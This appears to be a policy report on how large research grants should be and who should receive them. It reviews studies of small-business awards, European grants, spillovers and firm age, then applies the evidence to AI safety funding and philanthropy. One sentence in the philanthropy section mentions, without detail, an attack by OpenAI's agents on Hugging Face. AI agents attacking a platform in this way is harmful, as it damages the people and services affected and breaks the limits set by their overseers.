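In the 2014 draft, Howell recommends moving money from second awards to more first awards. One $1m second award would have paid for six or seven more first awards. The average competition in her 2019 data had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners, so that would have been enough for most of the losers. Her estimates apply only to firms near the cut-off, and the extra grants would have gone to firms well below it. But if the rankings do not predict success, those firms may not have been much worse.

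### Large grants in Europe

The European Union copied the American programme in 2014 with its SME Instrument, for firms with fewer than 250 employees, but made the main grants much larger. They ranged from €0.5m to €2.5m, averaged €1.6m, and usually covered 70 per cent of a project's cost. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) compared winners and losers near the cut-off in 176 competitions. The grants raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31 per cent and staff numbers by 24 to 33 per cent. They also raised the chance of attracting private investors by 7 to 12 percentage points; only 4 per cent of applicants had such investors beforehand. The effects were larger in younger firms and in those with fewer assets, which matches the pattern by firm size in the previous section.

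Howell found similar effects for the first American award but mostly not for the second, although the European grants were even larger than the second award. The most likely reason is that European firms could apply for the large grant directly. Only about 12 per cent of applications came from firms that had already won one of the scheme's small grants. A large first grant can evidently work, so the second American award probably had weak results more because it came second than because it was large.

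The same programme offered grants of €50,000 to test whether an idea was feasible. Santoleri and colleagues report that these had no effect on firms' performance, and suggest the grants were too small and paid for work too far from the market. Among the main grants, the larger ones accounted for most of the gains. Neither result shows which size achieves most per euro, since a grant of €2m can achieve more than one of €1m and still achieve less per euro. Firms with more ambitious projects may also have asked for larger grants.

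About 36 per cent of applicants met the experts' standard but got no grant because the programme's budget had run out. They received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence instead, and did no better afterwards than firms without one. So the experts' approval did not make up for the lack of a grant, at least for companies looking for investors.

Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same scheme. They found that the €50,000 grants raised the number of patent applications by about 74 per cent. The large grants, which averaged €1.25m among the firms they studied, raised investment but had no significant effect on patents.

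This study deserves less weight for several reasons. Levratto and Quignon had no data on rejected applicants, so they matched winners with similar firms that may never have applied. This matching cannot account for any new idea that led the winners to apply. Their main estimate for the large grants is based on only 54 firms, including the comparison firms. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 60 per cent to a near tripling, which easily includes the gains that Santoleri and colleagues found. Their estimates are also too imprecise to show that small and large grants differ in their effects.

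One study's estimate that each extra patent from the small grants cost €90,000 to €102,000 is not usable. It was calculated by multiplying a proportional effect (0.555 on a logarithmic scale) by the number of firms, as if each firm had filed 0.555 extra patents. The estimate therefore can't show that the small grants produced patents at a lower cost than the €1.3m implied by the other study.

Levratto and Quignon also conclude that a larger grant has the same effect on patenting as a smaller one. However, every grant in their test of this was €50,000. The test compared grants by their size relative to the firm's assets, and it measured the firm's debt rather than its patents.

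### Freedom to choose the project

Howell concludes from a decade of such work that a programme's design matters more than the amount it spends. Her best evidence comes from the US Air Force, which also gives small-business awards. The Air Force traditionally asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

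Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Again they compared firms on either side of the cut-off. Winning an open competition raised the chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional competition raised none of these, but it did raise the chance of winning another award from the same programme.

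Part of the benefit of open competitions seems to come from letting firms choose the project. Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, but this does not seem to explain all of the difference, because the open awards also worked for firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when the topic was less narrowly defined. Another part of the benefit may come from the Air Force's buying power, because a winner could show investors that a very large customer was interested, which is something a research council with no plans to buy anything cannot offer.

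Another problem with both the conventional awards and the Department of Energy's was that some firms kept returning for more grants. Seven companies in the energy data had each applied more than 50 times, and Howell found that each earlier award reduced the effect of the next one on patents by 20 per cent. If that reduction compounds, the effect is about half as large after three awards. In both programmes, grants to larger firms that won many awards seemed to displace private investment. Many small grants spread the money only if they go to different recipients, and a funder that counts grants rather than recipients could easily miss this.

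### Grants to scientists

Unlike companies, university scientists usually have an employer that pays their salary and provides a laboratory. Studies of scientists also measure papers and citations rather than patents and investment. The evidence for small grants tends to be even clearer in these studies than in studies of companies.

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) looked at university researchers in three fields funded by Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Researchers with more money published more and received more citations, but the relationship was weak and flattened as grants grew, so large grants achieved less per dollar. Researchers whose funding rose did not reliably produce more afterwards. Fortin and Currie argue that concentrating money on an elite would make sense only if doubling a grant more than doubled its results.

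The Canadian comparison is observational. Panels tend to give larger grants to researchers they expect to do well, which should make large grants look better than they are, so the weak relationship is more striking. But many of the researchers studied had other funding. If someone with a small council grant also had a large one from elsewhere, their output would wrongly count in favour of small grants.

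Ohniwa and colleagues (2023) studied which Japanese grants in the life sciences and medicine lead to new topics. They looked for keywords that were about to become much more common, and counted how often grant holders' papers contained them before and after the award. Larger grants had more such keywords per researcher, but the smallest grants, those under 5 million yen (a few tens of thousands of pounds) a year, had the most per yen. A keyword that becomes popular is not necessarily important, and the measure favours fields where popular topics change quickly.

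*Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed the wider literature, screening 3,567 articles and examining 92 closely. Most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found constant or diminishing returns to grant size. This agreement is some evidence, but less than the number of studies suggests, because many of them share the weaknesses of the Canadian study.

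University grants of this size are cheap partly because universities already pay some of the costs of the research. A grant of £30,000 may pay for materials and a student's time in a laboratory that already exists. An independent non-profit would have to cover the researcher's salary, an office and an accountant from the same sum.

The best-known evidence for generous support is about its length and flexibility. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The charity funds people rather than projects, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, while the National Institutes of Health grants had shorter review cycles and defined the work in advance. The charity's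 scientists published about 40 per cent more papers, and nearly twice as many that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published more papers that did badly by the standards of their own earlier work, as one would expect of people who take more risks.

The institute picks scientists it expects to flourish, and the study could adjust only for observable differences. Its scientists also got more money and prestige, so the study cannot separate the effect of freedom from that of funding. It still suggests that shortening each grant to spread a budget could be a mistake. A funder can give many researchers modest sums for five years, and the Canadian and Japanese results provide no evidence against doing so.

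### What each grant costs to run

Some costs do not shrink with the grant, so making grants as small as possible is not best, even if results rise more and more slowly as grants get larger.

One of these costs is reviewing. Four experts assessed each proposal to the European programme, and each expert received €450 for every four proposals, so the fees came to €450 per proposal. The programme received 14,904 applications and awarded 719 grants, or about 21 applications per grant, so the experts' fees were around €9,300 per grant. That is about 0.6 per cent of the average grant of €1.6m, but it would be almost a fifth of a €50,000 grant. The funder also has to draw up contracts and check reports.

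Applicants usually bear a larger cost. Investors and founders told Howell that an application to the American programme could take one or two employees two months of full-time work. With 11 applicants for every 1.7 awards, that would be 13 to 26 months of work per award. Assuming a month of an employee's time costs $8,000, this work would cost applicants a total of $104,000 to $207,000 for each $150,000 award. Many applications must take less time, but the costs could still use up much of the value of a small grant, and firms that get nothing bear most of them.

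Grants also achieve little when they are too small to fund a viable team. An engineer hired half-time for four months is unlikely to get much done, and if an experiment needs £400,000 of computing, none of ten groups with £40,000 each can run it.

The best size of a grant depends on these costs and on how fast returns fall. Suppose that each grant costs the funder a fixed amount F to run, and that the recipient needs a minimum amount m before it can produce anything. Above this minimum, results grow with the square root of the money, so that four times as much money gives twice the results. For a grant of size g:

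results per pound = √(g − m) ÷ (g + F)

This is highest when one more pound per grant raises results and costs by the same proportion, which happens when:

g = F + 2m

If F is £20,000 and m is £90,000, roughly the cost of one researcher for a year, the best grant is £200,000. The table gives the results per pound, including running costs, for other grant sizes, with the result for the best size set at 100.

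| Size of grant | Number of grants from £6.6m | Results per pound |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 55 | 55 |
| £150,000 | 39 | 96 |
| £200,000 | 30 | 100 |
| £400,000 | 16 | 88 |
| £1m | 6 | 62 |
| £2m | 3 | 45 |

The numbers are invented, but two features of the example do not depend on the exact figures. First, the minimum counts twice in the formula and the running cost only once, so finding out what a team needs matters more than trimming the paperwork. Second, making grants too small does more harm than making them too large. In the example, halving the best size loses 45 per cent of the results, because most of each grant goes on reaching the minimum, while doubling it loses only 12 per cent. A funder who is unsure of the minimum should therefore err towards larger grants.

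The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Best size of grant |
|---|---|
| None | £200,000 |
| Running cost of £100,000, to include applicants' time | £280,000 |
| Minimum of £300,000, for a team of three | £620,000 |
| Returns that fall more slowly (power of 0.8 instead of a square root) | £530,000 |

If results above the minimum rose in proportion to the money, there would be no best grant size, and the funder should give everything to one recipient. Fortin and Currie tested for this proportional rise in Canada and did not find it. A funder can also lower the minimum by paying for the indivisible part separately. For example, if it buys computing time in bulk and lends it to several groups, each grant has to cover only salaries, and smaller grants become worthwhile.

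The length of a grant also affects how much time goes into applications relative to research. If an application takes four months of one person's time and one in five succeeds, researchers spend 20 months on applications for each grant awarded. A one-year grant for three people pays for 36 months of work, so applications take more than half as much time as the research. If the grant lasts three years, they take less than a fifth as much.

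### Starting small and then paying more

A funder can give many groups enough money for a first test and then give much more to those with promising results, so it does not have to settle on a grant size at the start.

Suppose a funder has £3m and ten applicants, two of which would each make an important discovery if given £1m. The funder cannot tell which two. If it funds three at random, it can expect 0.6 discoveries. If it first tests all ten with grants of £100,000 each, and can then identify the two good groups, it can spend the remaining £2m on them and get two discoveries. If it learns nothing from the tests, it can fund only two groups at random, and can expect 0.4 discoveries.

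The tests do not have to be very accurate. They are worth their cost once they raise the chance of choosing a good group from 20 to 30 per cent, even if they have no other use. But each test has to be large enough to be informative. The European grants of €50,000 may have been too small, while the American awards of up to $150,000 were large enough.

The American rules for the second step discouraged groups from changing their plans, even though a group often learns from a first test that it should do something different. A funder could instead let groups rewrite their plans and ask only what they would do with the money now. It should also check what other funding each group has won since its first grant, because the most impressive applicant may by then need the money least.

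Cutting the second step and putting the money into more first grants carries a risk that Howell's estimates cannot measure. Some firms may have spent two months applying for $150,000 only because doing so gave them a chance at $1m. Without that chance, the first competition might attract fewer or different applicants.

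## Whose research benefits others most?

A small firm may do more extra research per public pound than a large one, but the large firm's research could still help more people. That depends largely on spillovers, the benefits that reach people outside the firm. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimates that £1 of research produces between £5 and £20 of value for society. These averages don't show whose research is worth most. Studies that compare recipients disagree about whether small or large firms benefit others more, partly because many small firms are also young, and a firm's age seems to matter more than its size.

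### Niches and busy fields

The best-known evidence in favour of large firms comes from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which separates two effects that one company's research has on others. Companies that use similar technology can learn from the research, and companies that sell similar products may lose customers to the innovator. A maker of car engines and a maker of aircraft engines, for example, can learn from each other without competing.

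To measure how close two firms are in technology, economists sort each firm's patents into technology classes and calculate the share in each class. They then compare the shares:

closeness of firms i and j = Σ(sᵢₖ × sⱼₖ) ÷ √(Σsᵢₖ² × Σsⱼₖ²)

Here sᵢₖ is the share of firm i's patents in class k, and each sum runs over all classes. Closeness is one if two firms have the same mix of patents and zero if they have no class in common. Suppose firm A has half its patents in computer chips and half in software, and firm B has half in software and half in telecoms. Their closeness is 0.25 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. Firm C, which patents only in hydraulic engineering, has a closeness of zero to both.

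The next step is to add up the research spending of all other firms, weighted by closeness, and test whether a firm does better when this pool of research it could learn from grows. Firms in a booming field may all expand at once without learning from each other, so Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending whether or not a field is booming. They found that firms gained much more by learning from others' research than they lost to rivals, and that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that did it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* and found spillovers of broadly similar size.

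Smaller firms' research had lower returns for society, because these firms worked more in technological niches. In the example, an extra £1m of research at firm A adds £0.5m to firm B's pool, while the same sum at firm C adds nothing. In a 2005 draft, Bloom and colleagues concluded that governments may be wrong to focus their support on small and medium-sized firms, as they usually do.

This is a serious argument against favouring small firms, but the measure can miss the benefits of starting a new field. The first firm in a field has no neighbours, so its research appears to benefit nobody, even if a hundred firms later follow it. Bloom and colleagues also used a second measure, which allows research in one class to benefit firms in related classes, but it still relies on links that already exist. Their data cover publicly traded companies, and even a "smaller" one is usually far bigger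 than a research group of 20 people.

In 1996, Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper made another argument for large firms, which Akcigit and Kerr (2018) summarise in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*. A large firm can spread the cost of a discovery over more output. If a £1m project saves 10p on every unit produced, a firm that makes 100 million units a year saves £10m, while a firm that makes one million saves £100,000 and would probably not fund it. The same discovery does more good in the larger firm, provided that the smaller one cannot easily sell it to others. In surveys from 1979 to 1989, larger American firms tended to devote a greater share of their research to production processes, which is consistent with this argument, though the correlation was only 0.22.

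Large firms can spread the cost of research over more output, but this is a weaker argument for subsidising their research than for having them do it. A company that saves £10m from a project keeps much of the gain, so it has a strong reason to pay for the project itself, and a grant is less likely to lead to extra research. If everyone can copy the discovery for free, its total benefit doesn't depend on the size of the firm that made it.

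### Research that leads somewhere new

Akcigit and Kerr themselves are more favourable to small firms. They distinguish research that improves a firm's existing products from research that develops products new to the firm. A new firm has no products to improve, so all its research is of the second kind.

One study examined 23,927 American firms that obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. It classed a patent as an improvement to existing work if at least half of its references were to the firm's own earlier patents, and as exploratory otherwise. Exploratory patents later received more citations from other firms, which suggests that those firms found more in them to build on. Larger firms cited their own patents more often, and in a 2008 survey they reported putting a smaller share of their research into areas where they had no sales yet.

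Major inventions also made up a modestly larger share of small firms' patents. On average, about 10 per cent of a firm's patents ranked in the top tenth of their technology class by outside citations. The share was about one percentage point lower in a firm with 370 employees than in one with 17. The study left out firms that tried to invent something but never obtained a patent. If small firms fail in this way more often, looking only at their patents exaggerates what a pound spent on them achieves.

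In Akcigit and Kerr's model, existing firms' exploratory research produces 54.5 per cent of the growth from innovation, new entrants produce 25.7 per cent and improvements to existing products produce the rest. In the model, the difference between small and large firms comes from what they choose to work on, rather than how capable their researchers are. If that is right, a funder could get exploratory work from a large organisation by paying for it specifically.

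Akcigit and Kerr's conclusions became more cautious over time. They wrote in the abstract of their 2010 draft that entrants and small firms have relatively higher spillovers to growth. In the 2016 abstract, they claimed only that research on existing products grows "moderately faster" with firm size than exploratory research does.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, directly measured the spillovers from small-business grants in the same US Department of Energy programme that Howell studied. Some states top up the federal grants, so similar technologies can receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to their promise. According to the US National Academies, Myers and Lanahan compared the texts of grants and patents to find the technology classes that each grant might affect, so they could count patents by firms that had no grant and never cited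 a firm that did.

For every patent a recipient produced, others produced three more. A funder that counted only the recipients' patents would miss three quarters of the total. About 60 per cent of the extra patents went to inventors in the United States, and the rest to inventors abroad.

Many of these patents were in technologies quite different from those the grants targeted. This weakens the argument about niches, because measures based on closeness give little or no weight to benefits in distant fields. However, Myers and Lanahan studied only small firms. Grants to large firms might have led to as many extra patents, or more, so the result shows that research in small firms can have large spillovers, but not that they are larger than those from research in large firms.

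### Skilled staff in established firms

Research needs skilled people, and a subsidy cannot quickly create more of them. Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) built a model of the economy around this limit in *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth*. In the model, skilled staff either do research or keep a business running, for example as managers. Some firms are better at innovating than others, and good ones can lose the ability over time. When a weak firm stays open, it keeps people who could have done research at a better one.

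A subsidy for running costs keeps more weak firms open, which leaves fewer skilled staff for other firms. A research subsidy does less harm, but weak and strong firms both receive it and compete for the same people. Part of the money then goes on higher wages, which new firms must also pay, so they do less research.

The authors estimated the model using data on innovative American firms from 1987 to 1997 and simulated several policies. Welfare here means the value of people's consumption over time.

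| Policy | Annual growth | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 2.26% | – |
| Research subsidy to existing firms, costing 1% of GDP | 2.34% | +0.6% |
| Subsidy to existing firms' running costs, costing 1% of GDP | 2.24% | −0.2% |
| Subsidy to new entrants, costing 1% of GDP | 2.25% | −1.6% |
| Best research subsidy to existing firms (39% of their research costs) | 2.51% | +1.2% |
| Best tax on existing firms' running costs (69%) | 2.54% | +1.4% |

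In this model, subsidising established firms' running costs lowers growth, but subsidising their research raises it slightly. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that research subsidies are ineffective and that taxing running costs works better, because the tax drives out weak firms and frees their staff. Yet in their own results, the best research subsidy achieves nearly as much growth as the best tax. That subsidy would cost roughly 3 per cent of GDP or more, and the model leaves out any harm from raising taxes to pay for it.

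The results also give little support to paying for as many new firms as possible. The entry subsidy nearly triples entrants' innovation, but existing firms cut back and overall growth falls slightly.

These are simulations, and they changed considerably between versions of the paper. In a 2013 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a subsidy to existing firms' research worth 5 per cent of GDP would reduce welfare by about 1.5 per cent. The published version does not test the same subsidy, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but its tone on such subsidies is clearly different.

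The mechanism is more credible than the exact percentages. A grant might, for example, let a large firm keep five specialists who would otherwise have left to start a company. A grant of a few million pounds might also affect wages in a field where only a few hundred people can do the work, though it would not affect them across a whole economy.

### Growth per subsidy dollar

Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček (2025), in *The Bang for the Buck*, try to compare groups of firms on a single scale. They ask how much economic growth a government gains per dollar if it makes its research subsidy slightly more generous:

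growth gained per subsidy dollar = rise in the economy's growth rate ÷ rise in the government's subsidy bill

For a group of firms, they calculate this as:

A = Σ(mᵢ × gᵢ × εᵢ) ÷ Σ(rᵢ × (1 + ψεᵢ))

The top half is the gain in growth. For each firm i, it multiplies the firm's share of all sales (m), its growth rate (g) and how strongly it responds to the subsidy (ε). A firm therefore adds most to growth if it is large, already growing fast and responsive to the subsidy.

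The bottom half is the cost, which starts from the firm's share of all research spending (r). The 1 in the brackets represents the more generous subsidy on research the firm was already doing, and ψε represents the subsidy on the extra research. The number ψ describes how steeply costs rise as a firm tries to innovate faster. The paper sets ψ at two, so doubling the rate of innovation costs four times as much.

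Nobody can observe a single firm's response to a subsidy directly, so the authors derive it from economic theory:

εᵢ = (research spending ÷ profits) ÷ (ψ − 1)

When ψ is two, a firm's response to cheaper research equals the ratio of its research spending to its profits. The firm already balances the cost of research against the profits it expects from it, so this ratio indicates how much a lower cost would change its plans.

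Two hypothetical firms each have 1 per cent of all sales and 1 per cent of all research spending. Each spends half as much on research as it makes in profit, but one grows by 20 per cent a year and the other by 4 per cent.

| | Fast-growing firm | Slow-growing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in growth | 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Cost | 0.01 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.02 | 0.01 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.02 |
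| Gain per unit of cost | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The fast-growing firm gives five times the return only because it was already growing five times as fast. The formula assumes that a subsidy raises both firms' growth by the same *proportion*, which means more percentage points for the faster one. The study therefore assumed part of the advantage of fast-growing firms rather than observing it in firms that received subsidies.

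There is better evidence for how firms respond to subsidies. The formula predicts that small firms' research spending is about four times as responsive to subsidies as large firms', which matches separate estimates from 11 countries. A 2012 Australian tax reform provided another test, because it was more generous to firms with sales of 5 to 20 million Australian dollars than to larger ones. The smaller firms raised their research spending by about 20 per cent more than the larger ones, close to the prediction.

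They then applied the formula to profitable, listed American companies between 1980 and 2019. A value of one in the table means that subsidising only that group of firms would do as well, per dollar, as subsidising every firm.

| Group | Growth per dollar, relative to a uniform subsidy | The same, if a quarter of growth comes from other firms' research |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing (at least 20% a year) | 2.68 | 2.18 |
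| Young (up to six years since listing) | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Small (below-median sales) | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| Small and young | 2.37 | Not reported |
| Small and old | 1.02 | Not reported |
| Research-intensive | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Ignaszak and colleagues find that subsidising fast-growing firms returns almost three times as much as a uniform subsidy, and subsidising young firms about twice as much, although their summary gives the higher figure for both. Small firms look like a good choice only because many are young, and small but old firms have no advantage.

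The authors also say that spillovers do not change their results, and young and fast-growing firms do stay at the top. But the advantage of small firms falls from 39 per cent to 6 per cent when a quarter of growth comes from other firms' research, because small firms' research benefits other firms relatively little. This drop supports Bloom and colleagues' finding, though it relies on the same kind of closeness measure and so has the same limitation.

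A funder would struggle to use the top row, because the study identifies fast-growing firms by their growth over the same period in which it measures the return. An official choosing among applicants does not know which will grow. These firms' advantage also shrinks quickly in later years. Youth is easier to check, and young firms still outperform the others a decade later. But "young" here means recently listed, and a company may be ten or twenty years old when it lists. The data also omit the many young firms that fail before listing.

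The return of 2.09 already includes both how much extra research a subsidy causes and how much growth follows from that research. A funder who multiplied it by a separate estimate of how much extra research subsidies cause young firms to do would count that effect twice.

### Small and large teams

A project's team size may affect its content more than the size of the employer does. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It found that small teams more often opened new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Most of the difference remained when the same people were followed from smaller to larger teams, so it is not simply due to the kind of person who prefers small teams.

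They measured this with the disruption index. If a paper opens a new direction, later authors should cite it without also citing the older work on which it was based. If it develops existing ideas, later authors should cite both. The index sorts later papers into three groups:

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4.

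The main criticism is that the index also depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in this example had also cited a few well-known papers, and 100 later papers cited those but not the paper itself. The index would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although the research would be the same. Errors in the data can raise the index. If a database has lost a paper's references, it can't record later papers as citing them, so a paper with any citations gets the maximum score of 1.

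Reference lists and research teams have both grown over the decades, so part of the link between team size and disruption could come from the disruption formula. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) reanalysed the link with this in mind in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, and found that disruption fell only slightly as teams grew and rose again in teams of eight or more. The original finding is still plausible for very small teams, but it is too weak to justify a rule about how many people a grant should fund.

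The finding is about team size, which can differ from organisation size because small organisations can join large teams and large organisations can contain small ones. A disruptive result is also not necessarily more useful than one that makes an existing method reliable.

### Size, age and kind of work

The findings about niches and about exploration can both be right, because they concern different benefits. A small firm that explores an empty field helps few others at first. If it succeeds, other firms enter and the field stops being a niche. Closeness in technology measures how many firms can use a result now, while later citations measure how many eventually build on it.

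A funder should therefore favour work in busy fields if it wants results many others can use soon, and exploration if it wants new directions. It can usually tell from a proposal which kind of work a project is, without guessing from the applicant's headcount. Dyevre (2024) gives further evidence that the kind of work matters. Patents from publicly funded research were more than twice as likely to rely on scientific publications as those from private research, and they more often opened new technological fields. Small firms disproportionately cited the publicly funded patents, so public money can help small firms even when others do the research.

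A firm's age is a better guide than its size to how much its research benefits others, but the evidence is stronger for young firms that have already achieved something than for newcomers in general. The young firms in Ignaszak and colleagues' data had survived long enough to list their shares, whereas the entry subsidy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model goes to firms that have yet to produce anything. Howell's results for first awards are more encouraging about unproven firms, but she measured the awards' effects on recipients, not on the whole economy.

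In the cases economists have measured, small firms produce major inventions about a tenth more often than large ones. Additionality, the share of the work that would not happen without the grant, can easily differ between applicants by a factor of two or more. So if a small and a large applicant propose the same kind of work at the same quality, a funder should usually choose the one less likely to do it without the grant.

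## How far does evidence about companies apply to safety research?

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that do research in order to sell something. The finding that applies best to AI safety is that rich recipients tend to do less extra research per pound of public money, but the findings about whose research is most useful apply poorly. The case for funding small groups has also weakened, because private donors have begun to give some of them very large sums.

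### What the studies count

The company studies measure patents, jobs, sales, investment and research spending, not reductions in risk. A safety group that finds a way to detect deception in a model will probably publish the method rather than patent it, and may never have a customer. A study that judged safety grants by patents would therefore find almost no benefit, whatever the research had achieved.

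Some of the measures could even mislead. In the study of growth per subsidy dollar, recently listed and fast-growing companies gave the highest returns. Anthropic has just listed its shares, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times that of all of 2025. It looks like an ideal recipient, although its operating losses would probably have kept it out of the study, which covered profitable firms. An economics ministry might accept that conclusion, but Anthropic grows by selling more capable models, which are the source of the risk that safety research is supposed to reduce.

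Young companies that survive have also shown some merit, because a start-up whose product fails runs out of customers and investors. Survival is usually weaker evidence of merit for a safety group, which can continue without producing useful research for as long as a donor believes in it.

These problems affect findings about additionality less, because those findings don't depend on how good the research is. But the studies add up all of a firm's research, so they can miss money being moved from one kind of research to another. The Spanish survey, for example, records spending by firm and not by project, so Sancho-Bosch and Huergo could not tell which projects a subsidy had paid for. Suppose a lab receives £10m for safety research, withdraws £10m of its own money from its safety budget and spends that on training a more capable model. Its own research spending has not changed, so an economist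 would put additionality at one, although the lab does no extra safety research.

### Far above 500 employees

In the Spanish study, "very large" firms have 500 or more employees, and their average subsidy was €473,000. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and at its latest quarterly revenue it takes in €473,000 about every five minutes. Applying the Spanish result to such a company means extrapolating far beyond the data from a trend that was already uncertain.

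The reasoning behind the result, that rich firms can pay for their research anyway, probably applies even more strongly to a frontier lab, which has far more cash than a Spanish manufacturer. A grant to such a lab would therefore probably add little research that the lab would not have funded itself, but a funder cannot estimate how little from the Spanish figures.

A lab could be an exception because its safety team does not control the company's money and has to compete with product teams for staff and computing time. Managers may turn down a safety project that the company could easily afford. A grant for that project could change their minds, if only because the company would then be obliged to a government to do the work. This is plausible, but the company studies offer no evidence for it.

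### Philanthropists instead of investors

A small technology firm that fails to get a grant looks for venture capital, while a small safety group looks for a philanthropist, who is a much closer substitute for the government. A venture investor wants a share of the profits, so a firm becomes more attractive once it has used a grant to prove its technology. A philanthropist who funds safety research wants the same thing as the government, which is less risk for everybody. Once the government has paid for the work, the philanthropist has less reason to do so.

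This mattered less when philanthropists had less money to give. The largest philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, with over $1bn expected in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352m, more than four times the AI Security Institute's planned annual budget, though some of these grants will last several years.

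Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a non-profit that wants to automate part of the mathematical and experimental work on alignment. Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108m and another $52m that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

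The grant is worth about £119m, almost exactly what the Treasury promised the AI Security Institute in October. The institute reported £27m in total for the Alignment Project when it announced the programme's first 60 grants, some of it from private backers, including Anthropic.

By August, Resolution had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Most company studies would class it as a small firm, yet its base grant alone comes to about $3.6m per person. Another £1m from a government would add about 1 per cent to its funds and probably wouldn't let it do anything it couldn't already do.

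Resolution is an extreme case, but several other well-known groups have large private grants:

- Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, received $36m in November 2025, as Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended over $70m more for the next two years.
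- Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is due to get $68m over three years.
- FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured over $30m in 2025 from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The AI companies' founders and staff could give much more. Anthropic listed at a value of $1.5tn, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112bn at the listing price. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that new AI wealth could add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy. This estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both list and that donors spend a tenth of the new assets each year.

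These sums are for every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and AI safety may get only a small part. The OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI was worth about $130bn in March, has promised at least $1bn for 2026, but that money also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out only $7.6m in 2024. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may change their minds about giving by then.

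The amounts also rise and fall with the value of the companies. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' promise at $37.8bn, a third of the November figure. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. If AI shares crashed, donations and the labs' own safety budgets could shrink together. Public money need not shrink with them, so a government has some reason to keep a reserve for good groups that lose their donors. The reserve would achieve little while donors remain generous.

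### What donors do with the money they save

If a donor gives a group less because the government gives it more, the public money is not necessarily wasted, since the donor may spend the difference on other safety research. Additionality is then:

additionality = 1 − w × (1 − s)

Additionality is 1 − w(1 − s), where w is the amount donors withdraw for each public pound and s is the share of that amount they spend on other safety research. If donors withdraw 80p and spend three quarters of it on other safety groups, additionality is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. If they spend only a quarter of the 80p on those groups, additionality falls to 0.4.

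For now the lower value may be closer, because Coefficient Giving seems to be shorter of staff than of money. It describes staff time as the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by its staff, describes the same shortage and mentions that Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other funders, some with billions to give. People recruiting grantmakers have a reason to stress the shortage. But if they are right, money that a public grant frees may go unspent until somebody has time to assess another project.

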